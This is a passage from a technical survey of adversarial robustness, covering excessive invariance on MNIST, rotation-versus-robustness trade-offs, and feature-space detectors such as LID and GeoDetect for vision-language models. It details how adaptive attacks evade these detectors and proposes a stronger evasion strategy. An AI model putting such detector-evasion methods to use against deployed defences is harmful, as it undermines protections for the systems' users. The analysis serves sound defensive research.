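Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. If the budget ε is larger than ε*(x) and the network keeps the same label for every change within the budget, it must misclassify that member of the other class. If ε is smaller, larger changes that preserve the class may still fool the network, even if it is robust within the budget. A single radius avoids both problems only if every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of another class.

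Pixel distances do not always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Changing 20 pixels can turn an MNIST 3 into a 5, while shifting the 3 sideways can change many more pixels and leave it a 3. Replacing the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple is a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19, but random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A better distance would solve the problem but would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it and one example of each class could classify every image correctly by choosing the nearest example.

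The argument rules out some training targets, but it does not prove that every classifier must fail in one of these ways. A perfect classifier would get both kinds of example right, because it would change its label wherever the true class changes, even inside the budget. The conflict comes from requiring a constant label within a fixed distance of every image.

### Digits relabelled by people

To find out whether common MNIST budgets are too large, Tramèr and colleagues searched for perturbations that change how people read a digit. For each test image, their algorithm slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, and chose a close match. It then moved each pixel of the test image towards that match by at most ε. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits.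 An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Perturbation | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| About 25 pixels changed by any amount | 55% | – |

The search did not use any particular network, so Tramèr and colleagues could test several networks on the same images. The next table compares each network's accuracy under PGD, scored against the original labels, with how often it agreed with people on digits that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a defence that first rounds every pixel to black or white.

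| Network | PGD, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.4 | Agreement, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Trained on PGD at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The most robust networks agreed least with people. For perturbations within a network's training budget, this follows almost directly from the definitions, since a network that never changes its label must be wrong whenever people change theirs. Less obviously, training at ε = 0.2 already made a network worse than the undefended one on changes of 0.3 and above, although robustness to PGD did not extend beyond the training budget in the same way. The same group's earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also found adversarially trained networks more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended ones.

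Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 as a defence can cause this failure. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on a black background. People can see the new stroke, but rounding erases it and restores the old one. The pixel thresholds in Satkiewicz's network, which treat values below 0.365 as off, should similarly erase new strokes drawn at 0.3.

A certificate does not prevent this, because it can correctly prove that a network's label stays constant even where that label is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of the 100 automated examples, but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples. We would expect these levels of agreement from a network that never changes its label, because people had relabelled 37% of the automated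 examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

The experiment is small, and budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are far larger than those used for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 can fool people on CIFAR-10, and that 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. These results cast doubt on defences designed to withstand perturbations of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, but they don't show that the usual 8/255 is too large.

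### Why test accuracy stays high

A network can ignore changes that matter and still score well if its test set does not contain them. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A perturbation of 0.4 barely affects that number. But people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Tramèr and colleagues call such clues overly robust features.

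In their mathematical example, the class is determined by the sign of a true feature x₁, which equals +½ or −½. Another feature, x₂, equals +1 or −1. Its sign usually matches that of x₁ in the curated data, but elsewhere the two match only slightly more than half the time. Suppose the signs match in 99% of curated cases. A network that uses only x₂ is then about 99% accurate on those cases, and no perturbation below 1 can change its answer. But a perturbation slightly above ½ can reverse x₁, and with it the true class. Training for robustness to perturbations up to ε = 0.99 favours x₂, because an attacker can always reverse x₁ within that limit.

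In this example, forcing the network to ignore x₂ would make it rely on x₁, so adding one invariance can remove a harmful one. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by training networks against an attacker who slightly rotated and shifted each digit, then added an ℓ∞ perturbation. These networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

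Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, argues that adversarial training works by exploiting networks' tendency to ignore features that do not help separate the classes. On this view, robustness needs invariance, but ignoring features that determine the class is dangerous.

### Rotation against pixel perturbations

Most rotations of a photograph do not change its class, so the arguments about digits that become other digits apply less directly to photographs. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues nevertheless found a conflict between invariance to rotations and robustness to small ℓ∞ perturbations. They trained ordinary and group-convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, rotating the images by random angles. The largest allowed rotation varied from 0 to ±180 degrees in steps of 30. They measured how often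 a random rotation or a PGD attack left the network's label unchanged.

Wider ranges of rotation made both kinds of network more invariant to rotation but less robust to PGD. Shifts gave the same pattern. The effect was largest on MNIST. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* reports that an ordinary network's accuracy there under PGD at ε = 0.3 fell from about 65% without rotation to 20% with rotations through every angle. The average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, estimated with DeepFool, fell from about 5 to below 4. An early version of the study, *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), also described the drop on MNIST as very significant.

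The starting figure of 65% is surprisingly high for an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues measured 0% with PGD at nominally the same budget, though on a different architecture. Kamath and colleagues may have used a weaker attack or a different pixel scale. MNIST also exaggerates the harm from learning invariance to every rotation, because a half turn makes 6s and 9s hard to tell apart.

The reverse effect appeared when they trained networks on PGD examples. Larger training budgets improved robustness to PGD but made the labels less stable under rotation. They also combined the two kinds of training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 16-layer network, with test images either upright, rotated by a random angle, or attacked with PGD at 8/255:

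| Training | Upright | Rotated | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, all angles | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| PGD, all angles | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| PGD, then ordinary with all angles | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary with all angles, then PGD | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary with all angles, then gradual | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

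Adding rotations to PGD training lowered accuracy by 12 points under attack but by more than 25 on upright images. The ratio of attacked to upright accuracy rose slightly, from 56% to 60%. This suggests that the network had difficulty learning the combined task at all, although the comparison is imperfect because the images it still classified correctly were probably the easier ones. Adding rotations lowered an 18-layer network's accuracy less, by about 10 points under attack and 18 on upright images.

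The reverse effect is also small when measured by accuracy on randomly rotated images, which PGD training lowered from 34.0% to 33.1%. An undefended network already recognised rotated images so poorly that it had little accuracy to lose.

### A theorem about accuracy

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. One pixel, x₀, equals y with probability p, slightly above ½. Each of the other d pixels carries only a faint signal:

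xₜ = 2cₜy/√d + noise of variance 1

The signs cₜ form a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. A "rotation" shifts the d pixels xₜ cyclically and leaves the centre pixel, x₀, in place. With d = 10,000, each pixel's mean is only 0.02 from zero, but the sum of the values cₜxₜ has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, and its sign predicts the label about 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/√d, here 0.04, can shift every faint signal to match the opposite label. By the theorem, if accuracy under this attack is at least 1 − η, accuracy on randomly rotated images is at most ηp/(1 − p). With p = 0.6 and 60% accuracy under attack, accuracy on rotated images cannot exceed 60%.

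However, a classifier that uses only x₀ reaches both limits. Rotation does not change x₀, and the attack is too small to reverse it, so neither changes the classifier's label, even though that label is correct only 60% of the time. The theorem limits how accurate a robust classifier can be on rotated images, but it does not show that rotation invariance and robustness conflict. The proof adapts an earlier trade-off between accuracy and robustness, applying it to each rotation in turn.

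An earlier draft, *You can't have it all* (2020), claimed that no classifier can have both properties, while the later version says only that having both is not always possible. The draft also derived a bound that seems to tighten as rotations get larger, and illustrated it with accuracy under attack close to 100%. No classifier's accuracy under attack can exceed p in this model, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged, so the classifier in the illustration cannot exist. The draft's measure of rotation size is actually the step between allowed rotations, so quarter turns count as smaller than half turns even though they include every half turn.

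### Wrong invariances or poor training

One reply to these results is that designers have chosen the wrong invariances. This explains the MNIST relabelling experiment well, because the budgets included changes that people read as a different digit. It may also explain some of the robustness lost when a classifier learns every angle. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) notes that ordinary photographs have a natural orientation, so a classifier rarely needs to handle the full circle. Skin-lesion images have no natural orientation, so exact rotation invariance is desirable for them. All four of Kamath and colleagues' datasets consist mainly of upright images, and repeating their experiment on skin-lesion images would show whether the trade-off persists when every rotation is irrelevant.

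Another reply is that the apparent conflict comes from the training procedure, and Kamath and colleagues' own results partly support this. Training for one property and then the other mostly erased the first. Their gradual method increases the rotation range and the perturbation budget together as the learning rate falls. Starting from a network already trained on rotated images, it beat combining the two goals directly by 12 points on upright images, 9 on rotated ones and 4 under attack. But its accuracy under attack was still nearly 8 points below that of PGD training without rotations, so better training has not eliminated the loss of robustness.

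*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also favours changing the training procedure rather than the architecture. It proposes modelling the natural variation that a network should ignore and training on the worst examples that this model can produce. The choice of variation still matters, because a model that can turn a 3 into a 5 would train the network to ignore the difference between them.

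*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that equivariant layers alone improved robustness against PGD. Kamath and colleagues found that robustness fell as they widened the range of rotations in the training images, in both group-convolutional and ordinary networks. These results are compatible, since a built-in symmetry could improve a network's robustness and training that network on more rotations could then reduce it.

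## Distances and local dimension in feature space

Some monitors compare an image with other images, rather than with transformed copies of itself as symmetry-based defences do. The defender runs a stored set of clean images through the network and checks where a new image's features lie relative to theirs. If an attack has to push the features into a region that clean images rarely occupy, a measure of distance or crowding should reveal it.

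### Four measures of an unusual position

Let z be the new image's features at some layer, and let r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k be the distances from z to its k nearest neighbours among the clean reference images z₁, …, z_n. Three common scores measure how remote z is:

- k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance: the average of r₁, …, r_k
- Mahalanobis distance: √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the clean features
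- Kernel density: the average of K(z − z_j) over the reference images, where K is a bell-shaped function that peaks at zero

A large distance or a low density makes the image suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for clean features varying more in some directions than in others. If their standard deviation is 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 5 from the mean along the first axis gives a distance of 0.5, while a shift of 1 along the second gives 10.

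Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many. If F(r) is the probability that a random clean image lies within distance r of z, then

LID = lim r·F′(r)/F(r) as r → 0

When the data fill m dimensions evenly, F(r) grows like rᵐ and the formula gives m. In practice the defender estimates LID from the k nearest neighbours:

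LID ≈ −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹

For neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated local dimension is about 1.7. For distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but in the second the other distances are closer to 4, as they would be in a space of many dimensions.

The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends only on ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged, while the k-NN distance grows tenfold. This exact invariance under rescaling does not stop attacks. The detector works because clean images tend to have lower LID than adversarial ones.

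LID can separate points that have the same values on the other measures. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an artificial example of two points with the same number of neighbours, the same k-NN distance of 0.19 and the same density of 0.92, but with estimated LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

A single neighbour can also change the estimate sharply. If the nearest of the four neighbours at distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 moves in to 0.1, LID drops from 8.5 to 1.0. An attacker may therefore need to bring the features close to only one reference image.

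### The LID detector of 2018

Ma and colleagues argued that clean images lie near surfaces of fairly low dimension, and that an attacker, who can change every pixel, usually moves the image off its surface. The perturbed image's neighbours then tend to come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions.

Moving a point off a single surface can also raise its estimated LID. Suppose a point on a flat sheet has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack lifts it 4 units straight off the sheet. The distances become about 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.7, and the estimate rises from 1.7 to 5.9. The clean data still have two dimensions, so the estimate does not measure their dimension. The lifted point has no LID relative to the clean data, because a small enough ball around it contains none of them. The detector uses the estimate at a finite distance, not the limit that defines LID.

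To train the detector, Ma and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Take a batch of 100 clean images. Make an adversarial copy of each, and another copy with random noise of the same size.
2. At every layer, estimate the LID of each image from its nearest neighbours in the clean batch, 20 of them for MNIST and CIFAR-10.
3. Train a logistic regression to separate the adversarial images from the clean and noisy ones, using the LID at each layer as an input.

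The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, counting pooling, dropout and the final probabilities, so each image gave 26 numbers. The differences appeared mostly in the last, fully connected layers.

The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10. The comparison detector combines kernel density with the disagreement between dropout runs. The last column gives the LID detector's AUC when the single gradient step was the only attack used to train it.

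| Attack | Average ℓ2 size | Density and dropout | LID | LID, one training attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 2.74 | 70.40% | 82.38% | 82.38% |
| Many steps, stopping at the first error | 0.48 | 81.33% | 82.51% | 82.30% |
| 50 steps | 3.39 | 98.90% | 99.78% | 91.61% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 3.64 | 88.91% | 95.87% | 89.93% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.37 | 93.77% | 98.94% | 93.32% |

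LID beat the comparison detector on every attack and generalised fairly well to attacks it wasn't trained on. The dropout score generalised much less reliably. When it was trained on the single-step gradient attack, its AUC against the 50-step attack was 2.65%, so it almost always rated adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. Ma and colleagues suggested that 50 steps move an image well past the decision boundary, where the dropout runs agree on the wrong label. LID later had a similar problem with images far beyond the boundary.

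Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on 1,000 images. It added a penalty for high LID to the attack loss and searched for the smallest perturbation that satisfied both:

minimise ‖x − x′‖² + α( L(x′) + L_LID(x′) )

The attack used a separate search to set the weight α for each attempt. Against a detector that used only the layer before the final probabilities, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It always failed against the detector that used every layer. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective does not make detection harder. They contrasted this with kernel density, which Carlini and Wagner had made much less useful by adding it to the attack objective.

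### Attacks that go past the boundary

Athalye and colleagues took the same result as a sign that the search was stuck, since the attack had an unlimited budget. LID is differentiable almost everywhere, but it depends on which images are the nearest neighbours. The gradient gives a direction that lowers the score relative to the current neighbours, but it contains no information about other sets of neighbours, which may allow a much lower score. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, images optimised with the LID penalty either kept the correct label or still triggered the detector.

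Athalye and colleagues then removed LID from the objective and attacked the network alone, using a higher confidence setting. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, this setting, κ, is the amount by which the wrong class's logit must exceed all the others. Ma and colleagues had trained and tested their detector with κ = 0, where the attack stops just past the decision boundary. With the higher κ and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, the attack reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images and 98% of the clean ones.

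The 5% accuracy listed for the defence at the larger budget of 0.031 probably includes rejected images as well as correctly classified ones, since the detector rejected 3% of adversarial images and the network classified 2% correctly, which adds up to about 5%.

A plausible explanation is that high LID marks images that lie between classes. Suppose a perturbed image sits halfway between the cat cluster and the dog cluster, with its nearest neighbours at distances 4, 4.5, 4.8 and 5. Its estimated LID is 10.8. If a larger perturbation moves the image into the dog cluster, where its neighbours might be at distances 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the estimate drops to 1.7. The second image is more firmly misclassified, but its LID looks more normal. Athalye and colleagues left open whether a large LID is a basic property of adversarial images or a by-product of certain attacks.

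They also noted that Ma and colleagues had not intended the detector as a defence. Their 2018 paper uses it to demonstrate what LID can distinguish, and leaves attack confidence to future work. The attack therefore refutes the claim that the score is hard to evade, but does not contradict the measurements on low-confidence images.

The obvious repair was to train the detector on high-confidence images as well. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tried this using the networks that Ma and colleagues had released. They trained one detector for each confidence level, so the defender knew exactly which attack to expect, and another on a mixture of all five levels. The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 were:

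| Confidence κ | AUC, same level | Detected, same level | AUC, mixture | Detected, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 84.18% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 83.18% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 82.24% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 82.00% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 82.09% | 41.65% |

Retraining appears to help somewhat, since catching 40% of attacks is much better than catching 3% of Athalye and colleagues' images, but most attacks still got through. The two figures come from different attacks and settings, and Lu and colleagues do not report how many clean images their detectors rejected.

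Training on the mixture halved detection at κ = 0, which surprised Lu and colleagues. The detector is a logistic regression, so it can only use a fixed weighted sum of the layers' LIDs. If low-confidence attacks raise the LID at a layer and high-confidence attacks leave it normal or lower it, no single weight for that layer works for both. A more flexible classifier might do better, but Lu and colleagues did not test one.

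Low-confidence attacks were not always easy to detect either. Lu and colleagues also used the elastic-net attack, which limits both the sum of the absolute pixel changes and their Euclidean length. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on this attack caught 42.92% or 64.71% of its images, depending on how the attack chose its final perturbation. The 42.92% rate rose to 60.38% at κ = 10, so detection did not decline steadily as confidence increased.

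They then built perturbations on a different network and transferred them, which required no gradients from the target network or the detector. Many transferred images don't fool the target network, so a low detection rate means less here. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1.01% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack at κ = 0, but the network still classified 96.30% of them correctly. The elastic-net attack at κ = 40 was much more effective. On MNIST, the detector caught 31.25% of its images and the network correctly classified another 0.80%, so about 68% both fooled the network and passed the detector. On CIFAR-10, about 19% did.

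### Does a larger perturbation raise LID?

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to explain why LID detects attacks at all. They consider a clean point a, its perturbed version b, and another clean point c. If x is the distance from a to c, the perturbation has length δx, where δ is a fraction or multiple of that distance. Let y be the distance from b to c, and F_b(r) the probability that a random data point lies within r of b. Their main theorem says that, for a small η and enough data,

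ln(F_b(y)/F_b(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F_b(y)/F_b(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) − η)

This compares how much data lies within two different distances of b. Suppose 1% of the data lies within distance 1 of b and 8% within distance 2. Doubling the distance then multiplies the amount of data by 8, or 2³, which suggests three dimensions. With η = 0.1, LID is between 2.8 and 3.2 by the theorem.

Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that LID rises with the size of the perturbation, but the formula alone does not imply this. As δ grows, the denominator of each bound shrinks, but the numerator also shrinks because F_b(δx) moves closer to F_b(y). If the data fill three dimensions evenly around b, the two changes cancel and LID stays at 3 for every δ. The bounds also hold for three ordinary clean points, so they do not distinguish adversarial points from clean ones.

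A further theorem concerns perturbations that move b away from c. It raises the lower bound by replacing y/(δx) with 1/δ, and the paper treats this larger bound as its most important result. However, the proof shows only that the new number exceeds the old bound, not that LID exceeds the new number. For example, if the data fill three dimensions evenly around b, δ is 0.5, and b moves directly away from c, then y = 1.5x. The distance y is three times δx, so 27 times as much data lies within it. The supposed lower bound is about ln 27/ln 2 = 4.75, although LID is 3.

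The experiments give better support than the theorems. Weerasinghe and colleagues moved 50 images from MNIST and 50 from CIFAR-10 along the gradient of the training error, and the estimated LID did rise with δ. They measured LID in pixel space and increased δ to 2.5, so the longest perturbations were two and a half times the distance to another image in the dataset. Ordinary adversarial perturbations are near the small end of that range, where the computed bounds became numerically unstable.

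Larger perturbations were not always easier to detect in the 2018 experiments either. The single gradient step changed CIFAR-10 images by an average ℓ2 length of 2.74, but the LID detector recognised it less reliably than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which changed them by an average of 0.37. Those detectors used features from many layers, and a small change in pixels can produce a large change in features. Even so, the claim that larger perturbations have larger LID does not explain well when the detector works.

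### GeoDetect and the off-manifold argument

Sarah Erfani and James Bailey, who worked on the 2018 detector, also worked on *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that applies all four measures to vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. One such model, CLIP, turns images and captions into vectors called embeddings and learns to give matching pairs similar embeddings. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on the classes. It can also retrieve the captions that best match a picture. CLIP keeps the image and text embeddings separate, while ALBEF and TCL pass them to another encoder that produces a fused embedding.

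GeoDetect computes k-NN distance, Mahalanobis distance or kernel density at the output of the image encoder and applies a threshold. Its LID version follows the 2018 design, in which a logistic regression takes LID values from several layers as input. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues trained GeoDetect's regression on attacked examples. For ALBEF and TCL, the input also includes the LID of the fused embedding.

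The argument for the method starts from the observation that clean embeddings vary strongly along a few directions and very little along most others. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measure this in several ways, including effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. After a correction for the number of dimensions, all the vision-language models had a lower effective rank than a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet labels. Clean embeddings should therefore lie close to a low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, with plenty of unused space around it.

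The next step assumes that clean and adversarial embeddings both follow Gaussian distributions, and that the attacker wants to make them differ as much as possible. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues express this as maximising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they approximate by (z′ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z′ − z). Here z is the clean embedding, z′ the adversarial one, and Σ the clean covariance. They give the attacker's best choice as

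z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ z, with λ > 0

and say that it suppresses the components along the manifold and amplifies those perpendicular to it. From there they argue that adversarial embeddings leave the manifold and have a larger average distance to random clean embeddings. On further assumptions, this should also raise LID, k-NN distance and Mahalanobis distance, and lower the density.

The formula does not support the argument, because it shrinks every component of the embedding. In a direction where clean embeddings have variance v, it multiplies the component by λ/(v + λ), which is always less than 1. With λ = 1 and variances of 9 and 0.01, for example, it turns (3, 0.1) into about (0.3, 0.099). If the clean embeddings centre on zero, the Mahalanobis distance falls from 1.41 to 1.00, so the supposedly optimal attack looks more typical than the clean input. The formula also moves the point mainly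 along the high-variance direction, whereas maximising the divergence expression with a perturbation of limited length would move it along the low-variance one.

Real embeddings need not be centred on zero. CLIP's lie in a narrow cone, so shrinking them towards the origin could move them away from other clean embeddings. That would depend on where the cone lies and how it is spread, and does not follow from the formula.

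The conclusion about average distances has a separate problem. The theorem assumes that clean embeddings lie within α of the manifold and adversarial ones at least γ from it, with γ > 3α. Suppose the clean data are spread evenly along a line of length 100, with α = 0.1. A clean point at the end of the line has an average distance of 50 to the others. A point 1 unit off the middle is 10α from the line, but its average distance to the clean points is only about 25. The average distance to random points mostly reflects how central a point is, and depends little on whether it lies on the manifold. Distances to the nearest neighbours are a much better indication of that, so the detectors may work even though the theorem doesn't explain why.

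Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested the idea on CLIP with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs. The attacked embeddings had larger components in directions that clean embeddings rarely use, and they were reconstructed less accurately than clean embeddings from the ten main clean directions. This is good evidence that the attacks tested push embeddings off the manifold.

A successful attack may not have to move an embedding off the manifold of clean data. An attacker who wants a wrong answer does not need to maximise the difference from clean data, which is what the detector measures. To make CLIP label a dog as a cat, the attacker could steer the picture's embedding towards those of real cat photographs, which lie on the manifold. The off-manifold argument applies to attackers who try to maximise that difference.

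### Near-perfect scores on ordinary attacks

The main tests used perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm and ten attack steps. Some attacks also changed one word or word fragment in the text. The attacks targeted embeddings rather than a particular wrong label. One targeted the image embedding, another the fused embedding in ALBEF and TCL, and Co-Attack targeted image and text together.

Against attacks on the image embedding of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder (CLIP-CNN), all four measures reached an AUC of 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ImageNet was a little harder:

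| Model and target | LID | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-CNN, image embedding | 99.31% | 99.65% | 96.62% | 98.72% |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 91.85% | 98.60% | 99.94% | 96.78% |
| ALBEF, fused embedding | 78.77% | 51.92% | 81.41% | 66.83% |

The results for Co-Attack were close to those for attacks on the image embedding, but k-NN distance was hardly better than guessing when the attack targeted ALBEF's fused embedding. The k-NN detector uses only the image encoder's output, and this attack can change the fused embedding without making the image embedding look unusual. For caption retrieval with TCL on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the detector's AUC against this attack was 32.89%. It therefore tended to score adversarial images as more normal than clean ones, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

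Some of the high AUCs came with high false positive rates. On Flickr30k, LID detected attacks on TCL's image embedding with an AUC of 90.88%, but catching 95% of them meant rejecting 40.93% of clean images. On CLIP with a transformer image encoder (CLIP-ViT), LID had an AUC of 96.55% against Co-Attack and a false positive rate of 25.63%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared GeoDetect with MCM, a score for how well a picture matches the available class names. MCM did much worse in most tests, with an AUC of 65.47% for CLIP-CNN on CIFAR-10. However, MCM is a weak baseline for an attack detector because it was designed to spot pictures from unfamiliar classes.

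### Adaptive attacks on GeoDetect

For the adaptive attack, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues subtracted the detector's score from the attack's objective:

maximise L(z, z′) − 0.1 · s(z′)

where L is the original attack loss and s is the k-NN distance or LID relative to a batch of clean embeddings. The detector then used a different clean batch, so the attacker knew the method but not the exact reference images. These are the AUCs for retrieval on Flickr30k, before and after the attacker took the detector into account:

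| Model | Target | k-NN, ordinary | k-NN, adaptive | LID, ordinary | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-CNN | Image | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP-CNN | Image and text | 99.97% | 67.32% | 98.90% | 82.81% |
| CLIP-ViT | Image | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| CLIP-ViT | Image and text | 99.59% | 59.68% | 96.55% | 52.24% |
| ALBEF | Image | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
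| ALBEF | Fused | 54.84% | 49.82% | 74.26% | 89.83% |
| ALBEF | Image and text | 99.88% | 51.02% | 93.80% | 70.12% |
| TCL | Image | 96.10% | 51.27% | 90.88% | 77.15% |
| TCL | Fused | 32.89% | 50.57% | 84.72% | 91.83% |
| TCL | Image and text | 96.59% | 51.18% | 90.76% | 78.10% |

GeoDetect's k-NN detector falls to about chance on ALBEF and TCL, and does not do much better on CLIP. These results contradict the claim by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues that GeoDetect "continues to reliably distinguish adversarial from clean samples across all models". LID failed on CLIP-ViT, where the adaptive images looked more normal than clean ones under one attack and about equally normal under the other.

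The claim fits the LID results on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, much better. Adaptive AUCs there ranged from 83.82% to 94.67%, compared with 67.68% to 74.47% for k-NN distance. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues do single out LID as the stronger detector, but its failure on one model and dataset still matters because a defender cannot tell from the method which combination will fail.

The cases where the LID detector did better against the adaptive attack suggest that the attack was weak. An adaptive attacker can always submit the ordinary perturbation, so knowing about the detector should never make the attacker easier to catch. But on ALBEF's fused embedding, the AUC rose from 74.26% to 89.83%. Part of the rise may come from a change in the detector, which used batches of 64 with 40 neighbours in the ordinary test but batches of 32 with 20 neighbours in the adaptive one. The rest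 suggests that the search optimised LID badly, as it had in 2018.

The attack also optimised a different score from the one it had to evade. It computed LID from 20 neighbours on the embedding, while the detector for CLIP used 100 neighbours and combined several layers. An attacker who knows the detector could use its settings, average the score over many reference batches, as expectation over transformation does for random defences, and tune the weight of 0.1. The attack used that weight for every model and for both scores, even though k-NN distance and LID have different scales. The adaptive AUCs are therefore upper bounds on how well GeoDetect resists an informed attacker.

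The adaptive results also do not show how many of the images that passed the detector still made the model retrieve the wrong captions. If many no longer did, GeoDetect would protect the model better than an AUC of 51% suggests.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tried selective gradient descent, the method that Bryniarski and colleagues used to evade other detectors, and report that GeoDetect remained robust. The k-NN version is still vulnerable, because an attacker can use the weighted objective that already defeated it. A more direct test would replace both the attack loss and the detector's score with the single goal of moving the picture's embedding as close as possible to that of a clean photograph with different captions. The same approach, applied to logits, reduced detection by the noise test of Roth and colleagues to almost nothing. If the two embeddings became nearly identical,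 the model would retrieve the wrong captions, and the k-NN, Mahalanobis and density scores would all be close to those of a clean image.

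## Topology and activation pathways

Distance-based detectors examine where an image's features lie among those of clean images, while other monitors examine how activity spreads through the network, including which neurons respond strongly together and how separate groups join up. Many of these use persistent homology, a method that tracks how the connected parts and loops of a shape or graph appear and disappear as more detail is added. Persistent homology is unrelated to the γ-persistence of a classification, which measures how much random noise a label withstands.

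### Persistent homology on a small graph

Take a graph with five nodes, A to E, in which each edge has a weight giving the strength of the connection. Start with nothing and add the edges one at a time, strongest first, each together with its end nodes:

| Weight | Edge added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A–B | The component {A, B} appears |
| 7 | C–D | The component {C, D} appears |
| 4 | B–C | The two components merge |
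| 3 | A–D | A loop appears, A–B–C–D–A |
| 1 | D–E | E joins the existing component |

When two components merge, the older one survives by convention and the younger one dies. Here {C, D} is born at 7 and dies at 4, so its lifetime is 3. The component that began as {A, B} is born at 9 and never dies. The loop never dies either, because a graph contains no surface that could fill it. Node E joins an existing component as soon as it appears, so it never forms a separate one.

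A persistence diagram plots each component as a point, with its birth and death as coordinates. The point (7, 4) stands for {C, D}. Points far from the diagonal represent long-lived components, and points close to it represent minor ones. Loops have a separate diagram.

Bottleneck and Wasserstein distances compare two diagrams by matching each point in one with a point in the other, or with the nearest point on the diagonal if it has no partner. The bottleneck distance is the longest distance between matched points in the best possible matching, while Wasserstein distances combine the distances between all matched points.

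An input turns a neural network into a graph of this kind. The neurons are the nodes, and the edge from neuron u to neuron v has the weight

φ(u, v) = |w · h|

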